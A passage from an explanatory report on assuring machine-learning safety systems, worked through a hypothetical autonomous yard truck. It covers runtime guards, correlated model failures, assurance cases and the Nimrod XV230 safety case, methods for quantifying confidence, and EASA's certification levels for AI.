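The condition about information flow also does not prevent the lane and obstacle detectors from failing together, since both use the same sensors and low sun could affect both. Bansal and colleagues show that when this happens, their design, Synergistic Simplex, is riskier than Perception Simplex, though no riskier than the ML system alone. They call the increase marginal, but it depends on how often a lane error misleads the guard. Suppose that, without a guard, a lane error causes a crash 10% of the time and a missed obstacle causes one 90% of the time, and that a lane error misleads the guard half the time. When both detectors fail, the chance of a crash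 is then 10% with Perception Simplex, about 51% with Synergistic Simplex and 91% with no guard.

### When the guard has to recognise people

The main objection to guarded designs is that a guard may need ML itself. A lidar guard can detect an object in front of a truck but can't easily tell a crouching mechanic from an empty box. If it stops for both, the truck may be too slow to be useful. If it has to distinguish them, it probably needs a learned model, which someone then has to assure. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes a guard of this kind, which receives the same inputs as the ML component and predicts how risky the component's output is. Such a guard could learn to spot failures for which no engineer could write a rule, but it may fail on the same inputs as the component, such as an image that is too dark.

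One reply is to give the guard a different sensor and a simpler task, often just detecting that something is in the way. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-argument templates for a British defence laboratory, suggest giving the guard a different type of input and running it on a separate computer. The guards in their own example use no ML. A laser scanner supplies its own light, so dusk and dark coats should affect it less than they affect a camera, but it can miss people lying below its beam.

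Engineers can also narrow the conditions in which a guard has to work. Bloomfield and Rushby propose "micro-ODDs", each with its own suitable guard. In dense traffic, radar could trigger the brakes, while on a motorway a guard could scan further ahead and reduce speed. Another assured component has to identify the current micro-ODD, but that may be simple enough to do without ML. In the yard, the scanner could check eight metres ahead on open lanes and three metres beside the docks, where a truck at 10 km/h stops in 2.7 metres. The company could even fence off the trucks' routes, much as a shuttle on its own track avoids the need for sophisticated perception, but it would lose some of the flexibility that made the trucks attractive.

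A third option is to put several guards in sequence. Nuclear power stations have a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that keeps the plant within a safe range, and a shutdown system. Only the shutdown system needs to provide the full assurance, while the limitation system makes expensive shutdowns rarer. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest something similar for cars. Suppose the main ML system classifies an object as a cardboard box and would drive over it. A simple emergency brake would stop the car abruptly, but a second ML system focused on safety could have changed lanes earlier. Engineers then need only claim that the second system keeps emergency stops rare, which is much easier to support than a claim that it prevents collisions.

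### Whether different models miss the same people

Designers may also use two different models in the hope that one will work when the other fails. Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to multiply the two failure rates to estimate how often both will fail, and experiments support them.

Even diverse conventional programs tend to fail together. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) reports that using two diverse programs makes failures 10 to 100 times rarer on average, a smaller gain than if the programs failed independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested 48 AI-written versions of a program. At least two versions failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

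Image models also share many failures. *Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation* (2023) compares 40 models and reports that their failures overlap by more than 40%, even between different designs. Within one family of models, the overlap was typically over 80%.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, combined object detectors in a driving simulator and counted both missed objects and false detections as errors. One detector was wrong about 19.4% of objects in an average image, while all five detectors in a mixed group were wrong about the same 4.4%. When they ran a single detector on images from five cameras, the shared errors came to 9.7%. Combining detectors helped less when their designs were similar. Two closely related detectors shared errors on 14.5% of objects, compared with 7.1%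 for two unrelated ones.

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated...*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) measured the correlation between two networks' errors, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same inputs. Small networks that read handwritten letters had a correlation of 0.71 when they shared their training data and 0.58 when they were trained on separate data. Using two different designs made almost no difference, perhaps because they differed by only one layer. Special training could reduce the correlation to zero, but it made the networks less accurate.

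If two networks each fail with a small probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, then approximately

chance that both fail = ρp + p²

Suppose each network misses one person in 1,000. If their misses have a correlation of 0.58, the second network catches only about 42% of the people the first one misses. Even at a correlation of 0.01, adding the second network can't reduce misses by more than a factor of 100. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that direct proof of better-than-human perception would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent networks would reduce this to 52 million in the best case, but with a correlation of 0.01 the proof would still take 37 billion. The networks in these experiments were much simpler than a car's, so the measured correlations may not apply to cars, though the formula still does.

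Models can fail together even if neither influences the other, because some inputs are hard for both. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) explains this with a "difficulty function", the chance that a program developed by a given method will fail on a particular input. Suppose 1% of the people two detectors must spot are kneeling, and each detector misses one in ten of those people and nobody else. Each detector then misses one person in 1,000 overall. If their errors on any one kneeling person are independent, both miss one kneeling person in 100, or one person in 10,000 overall. That is 100 times the one in a million obtained by multiplying the two averages. A second method helps most if different inputs are difficult for it, which is a reason to pair the camera with a laser scanner instead of another camera.

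### False alarms, and machines that cannot just stop

A guard can make a system safer but also unusable. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One checked the aircraft's position and orientation, another looked for images with unusual properties such as extreme brightness, and the third examined values inside the network.

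The network made errors on 20% of the images. Together, the monitors rejected about half of these, but they also rejected correctly processed images that made up 31% of the whole set. About three in four rejections were therefore of images the network had processed correctly. Some of these rejections were appropriate, because the images showed approaches outside the permitted range, which the position monitor was supposed to reject even if the network was right. Dario and colleagues still conclude that such monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

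In the yard, a detector that misses one person in 1,000 would leave the scanner to detect 1,000 people a year. If each truck's scanner also caused a needless stop once every ten hours, the fleet would have 10,000 needless stops a year. Managers might then make the scanner less sensitive or delay its response, as Uber did with emergency braking before the Tempe crash. Needless stops can also be dangerous, such as when a load shifts or a truck blocks the fire lane. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues list "overzealous guards" among the possible causes of unsafe behaviour in the wider system.

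An aircraft can't stop in the air, so if a monitor rejects the runway image, the aircraft can climb away and try again, but only while it has fuel. Simplex requires a fallback that keeps the system safe from then on, so engineers have to show what happens after the first evasive action. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues list alternatives to halting: correcting the course, continuing with reduced speed or capability, and returning to the starting point. An aircraft that can divert to an airport with radio landing guidance has a fallback that doesn't depend on the camera. If no such airport is within range, the aircraft depends on the network to land, so engineers need strong evidence about the network itself.

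### What the scanner has to do in the yard

A scanner that fails once in 10,000 demands on average may do worse for the people the detector misses. They are more likely to be lying down or half hidden by a trailer, and some of them may be hard for a laser to detect too. Suppose the scanner fails for one in 100 of them. The chance of a hit is then

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000 per crossing

This is 100 times the target. The fleet would hit ten people a year and kill one of them, instead of killing one person per century. A correlation of only about 0.03 between the two devices' failures would be enough to cause this.

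The company can't rule it out by waiting. To support a failure rate of one in 10,000 among the people the detector misses, the company needs about 30,000 such misses without a scanner failure. At 1,000 misses a year, that takes 30 years, the same time as testing the detector alone against the original target. Gottschalk and colleagues find that, for pairs of networks, proving that the correlation is low enough also takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

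But the scanner is a conventional device, so engineers can work out from its design what its beam will miss. They can also search recordings for people the detector missed and recreate those situations with dummies. At ten seconds each, 30,000 trials would take about 83 hours. The trials cover only the situations the engineers stage, and for everything else the company depends on their understanding of the scanner. If they find that a mechanic on a wheeled board lies below the beam, the company can add a lower beam or keep trucks out of the repair area.

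Retraining the detector can undo this work. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022) simulated a vehicle with an ML controller and a separate safety monitor. They observed that improving the controller could make the monitor less effective, and that further training could make the controller safer but the vehicle less safe. In the yard, suppose the old detector misses 10,000 people in ten million crossings, and the scanner stops the truck for all but one of them. A retrained detector misses only 5,000, but 50 of them are lying below the scanner's beam, so the number of people hit rises from one to 50. The scanner does not meet the whole target alone, so the company has to test it and the detector together again after every update.

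## Writing the assurance case and judging whether confidence is justified

By now the yard company has test results for its detector, an analysis of its scanner and a long list of assumptions. An inspector given these without explanation would have to guess which result supports which claim. The company therefore writes an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim about a system holds in a given context. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety.

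*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument as the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. The argument is the easiest part of a case to leave out because it can seem too obvious to write down. But the step from "the detector missed nobody in 3,700 test crossings" to "the detector misses at most one person in 1,000" is sound only if the test crossings resemble ordinary ones. Engineers often draw the whole case as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a common format.

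### A short case for the person detector

Because the scanner backs it up, the detector is allowed to miss one person in 1,000. The company's top claim is that, over the next twelve months, the person detector will miss no more than one in 1,000 of the people who cross a truck's path. The context for this claim gives the version of the detector, the definition of a miss, and the limits on place, speed and weather from the trucks' operational design domain (ODD). Three subclaims support the top claim, and much of the evidence for them comes from the documents that AMLAS calls for.

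| Subclaim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements cover the people and conditions found in the yard | A hazard analysis done with loaders and mechanics, and a year of recordings searched for unusual postures | Staff know how they move around the trucks, and the recordings show what they forgot to mention |
| The detector meets the requirements | 3,700 independent crossings without a miss, recorded on days that the developers never used | If the detector missed more than one person in 1,000, a clean run this long would happen less than 2.5% of the time |
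| The trucks in service match the system that was tested | The test images replayed on a truck's own computer, a check of the software version at every start, and a speed limit on board | The same software, hardware and speeds give the detector the same chance to find people |

The company then looks for defeaters, which are stated reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. An engineer points out that the people who labelled the test recordings saw the same camera images as the detector. If a mechanic in dark overalls under a trailer was invisible in those images, the labellers would have overlooked the mechanic too, and nobody would have counted the miss. The company had also filmed the crossings from above. Other staff label that film and find nobody the first group overlooked, so the company records the defeater as answered. If they had found two people the detector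 missed, the 3,700 crossings would have supported a miss rate no lower than about one in 510, and the top claim would have failed.

A mechanic raises another defeater, which is that someone may behave in a way nobody has recorded or imagined. The company can't refute this, but it notes that the scanner should still stop the truck for most such people. Its safety director accepts the remaining doubt in writing, under their own name, and agrees to reopen the case after any near miss.

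### How a reviewer works through it

A reviewer first checks the wording of the top claim by asking what would show it to be false. Nothing could disprove "The detector reliably finds people", because any number of misses is compatible with "reliably". The company's claim can be tested because it gives a rate, a period and a definition of a miss.

The reviewer then asks whether the evidence bears on the claim. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) recommend comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. A certificate for the trucks' brakes would be equally likely in both cases, so it doesn't support the claim. Having no misses in 3,700 crossings is about 28 times as likely with a detector that misses one person in 10,000 as with one that misses one in 1,000.

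To check the inference, the reviewer assumes that all three subclaims are true and looks for a way the top claim could still be false. In the yard, this could happen if the company starts repairing trailers beside the trucks' routes. Mechanics will then kneel there more often, and the overall miss rate will rise even though all three subclaims still hold. The case therefore needs another premise, that the mix of crossings stays roughly as it was during the tests, and someone has to monitor that mix.

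The reviewer should also look for defeaters that the authors missed, preferably by walking around the yard with the people who work there. Someone with the authority to stop the trucks must be responsible for any remaining doubt. The reviewer must consider the accepted doubts together as well as singly, because small ones add up. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, ten unresolved warnings from an automated code checker might be acceptable, but 100 would not.

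### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe at about 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage that had no automatic fire suppression and that the crew could not reach. The judge who led the inquiry published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) and returned to them in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017).

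The Ministry of Defence outsourced the Nimrod's safety case to the aircraft's original manufacturers, and it took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave found that no one who flew or maintained the aircraft at its base had helped to write it, and that very few there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session when 40% of the hazards were still open, including the one that destroyed XV230. The head of the ministry's project team later told the inquest that the team had graded an explosion in that part of the aircraft "improbable" and should have graded it higher, Army Technology reported.

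Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". An author who already believes the aircraft is safe has little reason to follow up an unresolved hazard. The 30 years were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because they included a history of fuel leaks and the aircraft had since grown older, flown more often and been modified. One modification, for air-to-air refuelling, added to the fire risk.

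The safety case did not cause the leak, and Haddon-Cave lists it as one of seven factors that built up over three decades. But he considers it the best opportunity anyone had to find the danger. He describes a dozen faults in military safety cases and seven traps identified by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York. Several of them are signs that a case has assumed its conclusion:

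- The authors set out to show that the system is safe and never asked what could make it unsafe.
- The summary says that all hazards are under control, but the hazard log does not.
- People who operate and repair the system had no part in writing the case.
- Trivial hazards get as much space as catastrophic ones.
- The case describes the system as its designers drew it, with no account of wear or later changes.
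- Auditors checked that the paperwork followed the procedure and never looked at the equipment.
- Nobody has used the case since the day of approval.

Haddon-Cave had seen GSN diagrams that were yards long, and warns that complexity gives false comfort. A diagram whose top box already contains the claim that the system is safe may also sway a reader.

These problems were already known in 2006. An earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard that safety cases were bureaucratic, that outside consultants wrote too many of them, and that auditors followed paper trails. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and having the people responsible for the equipment write them with help from those who use it. Such a case argues that risks are under control and shows where they are not. The government also created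 an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's procurement body, counts the regulator among the most significant results of the Review.

Renaming the case doesn't make anyone look for evidence against it. In the yard example, the company would do better to assign someone to challenge the case and to make sure that person's bonus doesn't depend on the launch date.

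### Gaining confidence by removing doubts

Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners about how they judge assurance cases for the 2024 study mentioned earlier. The practitioners most often mentioned review by colleagues, searching for defeaters, and comparing the case with a checklist. They preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about quantitative ones. The barriers they described to using any formal method included the added work, inadequate guidance, results that are subjective and hard to interpret, and doubts about whether the methods deserved trust. Nineteen interviews are too few to establish how common these views are, but the barriers explain why many published methods see little use.

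Eliminative argumentation builds the whole case around defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false. The team lists them and removes them one at a time with evidence, so confidence grows as the list shrinks. They can report a count, such as "five of six doubts eliminated". A manager can see from this what is left to do, but couldn't from "83% confident". The count can't be read as a probability, because the sixth doubt may matter more than the other five together, and any doubt that nobody thought of is left out.

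Some engineers write a separate confidence argument. In the safety argument for the yard, 3,700 clean crossings support the claim. In the confidence argument, the engineers justify that figure by describing who labelled the recordings, how the labellers were trained and who checked their work. Separating the two keeps the safety argument short enough to follow, but it can add a lot of documentation. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) reports that one method requires a confidence argument of at least 51 elements for each item of evidence. A case with 100 test reports would therefore need more than 5,000 elements.

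Assurance 2.0, the stricter style of assurance that Bloomfield and Rushby proposed in 2020, puts these activities in a fixed order. Authors first make sure that the subclaims, if true, establish the claim above them. A "sideclaim" states any condition this step depends on, such as the premise about the mix of crossings that the yard's reviewer found missing. Authors and reviewers then search for defeaters and either answer each one or accept it as a residual doubt after showing that the risk is small. In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby allow numbers only after that, once the case has been judged sound.

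### A small calculation

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident in the yard's first subclaim, 85% in the second and 80% in the third, the values Bloomfield and Rushby use in their illustration. How confident the assessor should be in the top claim depends on how the subclaims are related.

| Relation between the subclaims | Calculation | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | At least 0.55 |
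| All needed, independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 0.61 |
| All needed, each making the next more likely | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Any one sufficient, dependence unknown | The highest of the three | At least 0.90 |
| Any one sufficient, independent | 1 − (0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20) | 0.997 |

The yard's case needs all three subclaims, so the first three rows apply. Without assuming anything about dependence, the assessor can claim only 55% confidence. Assuming independence raises this to 61%. But the subclaims may well support one another, because a team that wrote good requirements has probably also run good tests. If the assessor is 89% confident in the second subclaim given that the requirements are right, and 95% confident in the third given that the first two hold, confidence in all three together is 76%.

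Independence matters far more when several lines of evidence support the same claim. Suppose the company wants to show that the scanner detects people lying on the ground, and its evidence is a geometric analysis, a set of trials with dummies and the manufacturer's trials. If the doubts about these three lines of evidence are independent, they multiply, and the total doubt is 0.3%. If they overlap completely, the total doubt is still 10%, which is 33 times as much. For example, both sets of trials might have used dummies in pale overalls, and the analysis might have assumed that everything reflects the laser as well as pale cloth does. All three would then be wrong about a mechanic in black. A reviewer who sees 99.7% confidence in a case should therefore ask for the evidence of independence first.

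Even careful rules for combining confidence can give a lower figure when evidence is added. Bloomfield and Rushby combine 95% confidence from testing with 90% from code analysis to get 99.5%. They then multiply by 90%, their confidence in the sideclaim that the two are independent, and get 89.5%, which is less than testing alone provided. Multiplying this way assumes the evidence is worthless if the sideclaim is false, but the tests would still provide 95% confidence. Allowing for that gives about 99%.

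### Bayesian networks, Dempster–Shafer theory and subjective logic

A Bayesian network is a diagram that represents dependence explicitly. Each node is an uncertain fact, each arrow shows that one fact influences another, and tables give the probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby work through an example in which engineers derive both a program and its "test oracle", the means of deciding whether a test result is right, from the same specification. If the specification is wrong, both are likely to be wrong, and the tests may pass anyway. With the example's probabilities, an incorrect program passes 33% of the time, and passing raises confidence in the program only from 98.5% to 99.5%. If the engineers first check that the specification is testable, an incorrect program passes 13% of the time.

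They admit that these probabilities were "plucked from the air". The drawing is the useful part. In the yard, the labels on the test images serve as the oracle, and if the company's written definition of a person leaves out people on wheeled boards, the labellers and the detector may both miss them. An arrow from the definition to both would show this shared source of error, which the list of three subclaims hides. The disadvantage is that somebody has to fill in all the tables.

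Dempster–Shafer theory separates disbelief from ignorance. An assessor who has read one report might assign 0.7 to "the claim is true", 0.1 to "the claim is false" and 0.2 to "the report doesn't tell me". Belief in the claim is then 0.7. Its plausibility, which is one minus the belief that it is false, is 0.9. Dempster's rule combines reports by multiplying the values that agree and scaling up the total to make up for those that conflict. A second report with the same values raises the belief to

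(0.7 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.7 × 0.2) ÷ (1 − 2 × 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.90

The rule assumes the reports are independent. If the second report summarizes the first, belief should stay at 0.7. Researchers have proposed many other combination rules, and Bloomfield and Rushby take this as a sign that nobody has settled how to apply the theory.

Subjective logic also works with belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which must add up to one, and can calculate them from counts. With r successes and s failures,

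belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2), disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) apply Subjective Logic to a network that detects traffic cones. The network found 2,334 cones in tests and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then add more uncertainty by hand, because the counts don't measure the quality of the test images.

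A reviewer should check what such a belief refers to. The 0.956 is practically the share of cones that the network found. It would be the same whether the claim required the network to find 90% of cones or 99%, even though the data almost prove the 90% claim and almost refute the 99% claim.

### Twelve methods put to the test

Graydon and Holloway, researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center, examined 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a relative of it, and one used weighted averages. They tried to reproduce each method's published example and then changed the inputs to see whether the results still made sense. They could reproduce ten of the examples, and for nine of those they found a change to the inputs that gave an implausible result.

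In six methods, good evidence could hide bad evidence. One test case had 21 hazards, and for one of them the evidence was very poor. The calculated support for the claim that all hazards were under control fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, and the method still rated the argument acceptable. Graydon and Holloway then described the first 19 hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence. The support dropped to 0.08, and the method rated the argument unacceptable.

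In another method, lowering confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced confidence that the system was safe from 90% to 86%. The method would therefore still rate the system as probably safe even if an assessor was almost certain that the list was incomplete. A third method used a questionnaire to judge hazard logs. Two engineers with a long record of incompetence could get a top score if they worked independently, attended the training and had their records on file.

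The developers of the 12 methods had little evidence to counter this. Only two groups had tested their method on people. One group asked 31 master's students to assess short arguments, and the method's results differed from individual students' assessments about as much as the students' own assessments differed between two attempts. Graydon and Holloway call this encouraging, but the group may have tuned the method to the same answers it used for the test. The other group surveyed 21 safety experts after a presentation, and 13 agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate. The experts may have wanted to please the presenter, and their opinion doesn't show that the method works.

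Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should rely on these methods to decide whether to put a critical system into service until there is strong, direct evidence that the results are trustworthy. They do not claim that the underlying mathematics is wrong. To obtain evidence of trustworthiness, they suggest checking whether different assessors get similar results from the same argument, whether different but acceptable arguments for one system get similar scores, and whether systems with high scores have fewer accidents.

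### Why some engineers still want numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the worst examples can't arise in Assurance 2.0. A subclaim with very poor evidence would fail the check for soundness before anyone averaged it with 20 good ones. They find the merged-hazards example contrived, since ten small test campaigns should each inspire less confidence than one large one. They also multiply by confidence in the sideclaim, so near-total distrust of the hazard list would reduce confidence in safety almost to zero.

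This answers the extreme examples better than the moderate ones. Suppose 19 hazards have 95% confidence each and the twentieth has 60%, which a hurried assessor might accept as "probably true". For a case divided into equally important hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby take the average, which is 93%. That number looks healthy, so people's protection depends on the human judgement that came before it. Bloomfield and Rushby present the calculation as a supplement to that judgement, and it may lead someone to notice the 60%. But they offer no trials with assessors, so the demand for evidence is still unmet. They have also withdrawn their earlier general advice to multiply the confidence in all subclaims, because the result was always very low in a large case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, the 2025 study quoted earlier, had used that advice. For a claim that a dangerous AI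 function would be offline within a week, the study calculated either 0% or 22%, depending on the formula. The 22% is correct, because each of the three estimates already assumed that the previous step had succeeded.

The better reason for using numbers is that decisions often require a comparison, and words can hide disagreement. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. Numbers misled people too: before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on calculated risks while engineers had serious doubts about the seals. A rough figure can still show whether a doubt matters. They suggest

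overall risk = confidence × risk if the argument is right + doubt × risk if it is wrong

The target for the yard's full case, which covers the detector and scanner together, is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. If the case is wrong because the scanner fails for the people the detector misses, the rate might be 10⁻⁵, as in the earlier example. With 95% confidence in the case, the overall risk is about 6 × 10⁻⁷, six times the target, and most of it comes from the 5% chance that the case is wrong. The company would therefore gain much more from another study of the scanner's blind spots than from improving a detector that already meets its requirement. The conclusion would be the same if the confidence were 90% or 98%.

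The belief assigned to a claim can also change while the system is running. Herd and Heinemann attach a safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold, to a claim in the case. For their cone detector, the indicator is the share of nearby cones that the network misses in each image. While the indicator stays below the threshold, belief in the claim rises slowly. When it crosses the threshold, a penalty immediately moves some of the belief to disbelief. A conventional Bayesian update would only add one failure to the count, which would hardly change the result after thousands of successes. The penalty makes the belief value useful as an alarm, but the value no longer estimates how often the detector fails.

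They demonstrated the method in a driving simulator, where the position of every cone is known. A truck in the yard has no such record of where people are, and its detector cannot identify its own misses. The company could count the times the scanner stops for a person the detector overlooked, but people missed by both devices would go uncounted, and confidence would keep rising until someone got hurt. The method also assumes that successive periods are independent.

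### Templates for AI systems

Writing a case from scratch is slow, so engineers reuse structures that worked before, as Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues did for autonomous systems in 2021. Lee and colleagues argue that recent AI systems, including generative models and agents, need additional structures because developers discover what a model can do after training it, there is often no agreed right answer to test against, and a supplier may update the model without the user's consent.

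Lee and colleagues sort the material of a case into three types of claim, five types of argument and seven families of evidence, and provide templates that combine them. They also provide patterns for recurring problems. One is for a system that has no certified predecessor and no reliable measure of correctness, so its owner can argue only that it is no worse than what it replaces. Another is for a model that keeps changing. The yard company could use this pattern for a bought-in vision-language model, because each update would reopen the subclaim that the trucks match the tested system. Lee and colleagues illustrate the approach with an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government, where a wrong decision can waste money and be unfair but does not physically injure anyone.

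A template helps authors remember questions they might otherwise forget and helps reviewers see what is missing. It also makes it easier to fill in every box without thinking, which is one of the traps Kelly lists. Lee and colleagues envisage software that updates a case automatically after each test. This would keep the evidence current, but someone would still have to notice when a new result undermines an argument.

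### Drafting and reviewing with language models

Language models can fill in templates quickly and in confident prose, which makes the trap more dangerous. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) covers engineering documents and designs in general, but its reasoning also applies to assurance cases. Tan divides a project into small units of work and decides for each whether AI should take part, how someone will check its output, and what happens if the check is inconclusive. In a trial on part of an aircraft wing, an AI-written program for the shape passed all 23 automatic checks on the first attempt. The calculated stresses also looked good, but there was too little evidence that a finer calculation would give the same values, so the procedure did not count them as a pass and referred them to an engineer.

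For the yard's case, software could check that every subclaim has evidence, that the cited files exist and that the version numbers match. Whether 3,700 crossings are representative would remain a matter of judgement. A signature under an AI-written argument is weak evidence that the argument is right. Tan cites an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, correct or not.

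Having a second model review the first is not an independent check either. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models that found substantially correlated errors, even between accurate models from different companies. Two models may therefore miss the same gap in the yard's case, just as two detectors may miss the same mechanic.

Searching for defeaters is a more promising use of a model, because a bad suggestion does little harm. An engineer could ask for 50 reasons why the top claim might be false and dismiss most of them in an hour. If one describes a case the company had missed, such as a mechanic on a wheeled board, the hour was well spent. If none is new, the company has learned very little and should go back to asking the mechanics for defeaters.

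## Getting a system certified and keeping the approval valid

After the yard company is satisfied with its assurance case, an outside body may still have to accept it and certify the system. The system's classification determines which law applies and which body decides. The yard's trucks fall under machinery law, whereas a drone with the same camera would go to an aviation authority. The assurance level determines how much evidence the applicant must provide, and the body judges whether that evidence meets its requirements.

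Aviation authorities are adding objectives for machine learning (ML) to an already long list of development objectives, and for now they keep ML out of the most critical functions. Vehicle regulators, by contrast, let a learned system do all the driving, as long as its manufacturer can show convincingly that it is safe enough.

### Why aviation's software standard does not fit

DO-178C requires developers to trace code back to requirements, which exposes code that no requirement calls for. This tracing doesn't work for a neural network. One of the detector's learned numbers might be 0.037, and the network uses it for every image, whether the image shows a mechanic or an empty lane, so no reviewer could say which requirement it fulfils. Cofer (2023), an engineer at the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, adds that the lines of code don't represent traceable design choices either.

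Test coverage can't make up for the missing links, because a single test case can reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review of certification approaches that found none sufficient at every level of criticality. Formal verification, runtime monitors and design restrictions each met only some of the objectives. An authority therefore has to decide which combination is enough, and it needs rules to do so consistently.

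### EASA's levels of AI

EASA sorts AI systems into four levels by the role they leave to people, as described in its paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the agency's latest guidance, explains how the levels are subdivided. The yard has an example of each.

| Level | What the AI does | What people do | Example from the yard |
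|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Have no direct contact with it | A model that counts trailers for the annual report |
| 1A, 1B | Helps people perceive (1A) or decide (1B) | Make every decision | A scheduler whose plan a dispatcher approves (1B) |
| 2A, 2B | Decides and acts, towards a person's goal (2A) or a shared one (2B) | Oversee it and can override it at any time | A scheduler that sends out its own plan while a dispatcher watches (2A) |
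| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Step in from a distance when it alerts them | A truck that calls a remote operator when it is stuck |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Nothing | A detector that triggers the brakes |

These levels don't measure how dangerous a system is. A level 1 system can kill people if pilots follow its bad advice, which probably makes it more dangerous than a level 3 system that dims the cabin lights. EASA therefore uses these levels alongside the assurance levels from A to E.

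On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposed rules for AI, which the AI Act requires it to write. They cover levels 1 and 2. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), comments closed in March 2026 and EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will fit the general rules to individual fields such as aerodromes. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that it deliberately set an initial cap on criticality and ruled out learning during operation. Developers must retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a documented change process. They must also choose measurable performance indicators and monitor them in service.

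The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to any wording that could give an AI system even limited authority over safety-critical operations. It also considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can follow how they reach a decision. Taken strictly, that would rule out most deep neural networks. EASA asks only that users get enough explanation to do their job and that developers add other safety measures where nobody can fully explain a model's internal logic. The two bodies disagree about whether people must understand a component before they depend on it or can rely on strong evidence about its behaviour and a good safeguard. EASA's position seems reasonable for a landing aid that a pilot can check by looking out of the window, but it is harder to defend where the pilot has no independent way to check.

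EASA went further in June 2026 with Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper, which is guidance, not law. It covers level 3, including operations where the human user is at a remote location or "not present during the operation". Comments closed on 12 August. According to mefby, EASA proposes two alternatives to constant human monitoring. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent system does the monitoring. Remote oversight depends on the AI detecting that something is wrong, which the robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian failed to do. Delegated oversight relies on what is in effect a guard, so it has the same difficulties with perception as other guards.

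Under the draft's idea of net safety benefit, EASA could lower a system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably makes flying safer overall. This would never apply to the most catastrophic failures. The idea departs from the usual rule that the level depends only on how severe the effects of a failure would be. A lower level may be reasonable for a system that prevents many accidents, but the developer would first have to prove the benefit, and there is little operating experience with a new system. EASA would let developers gather some of that experience in "shadow operations".

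### A standard that stops at level C

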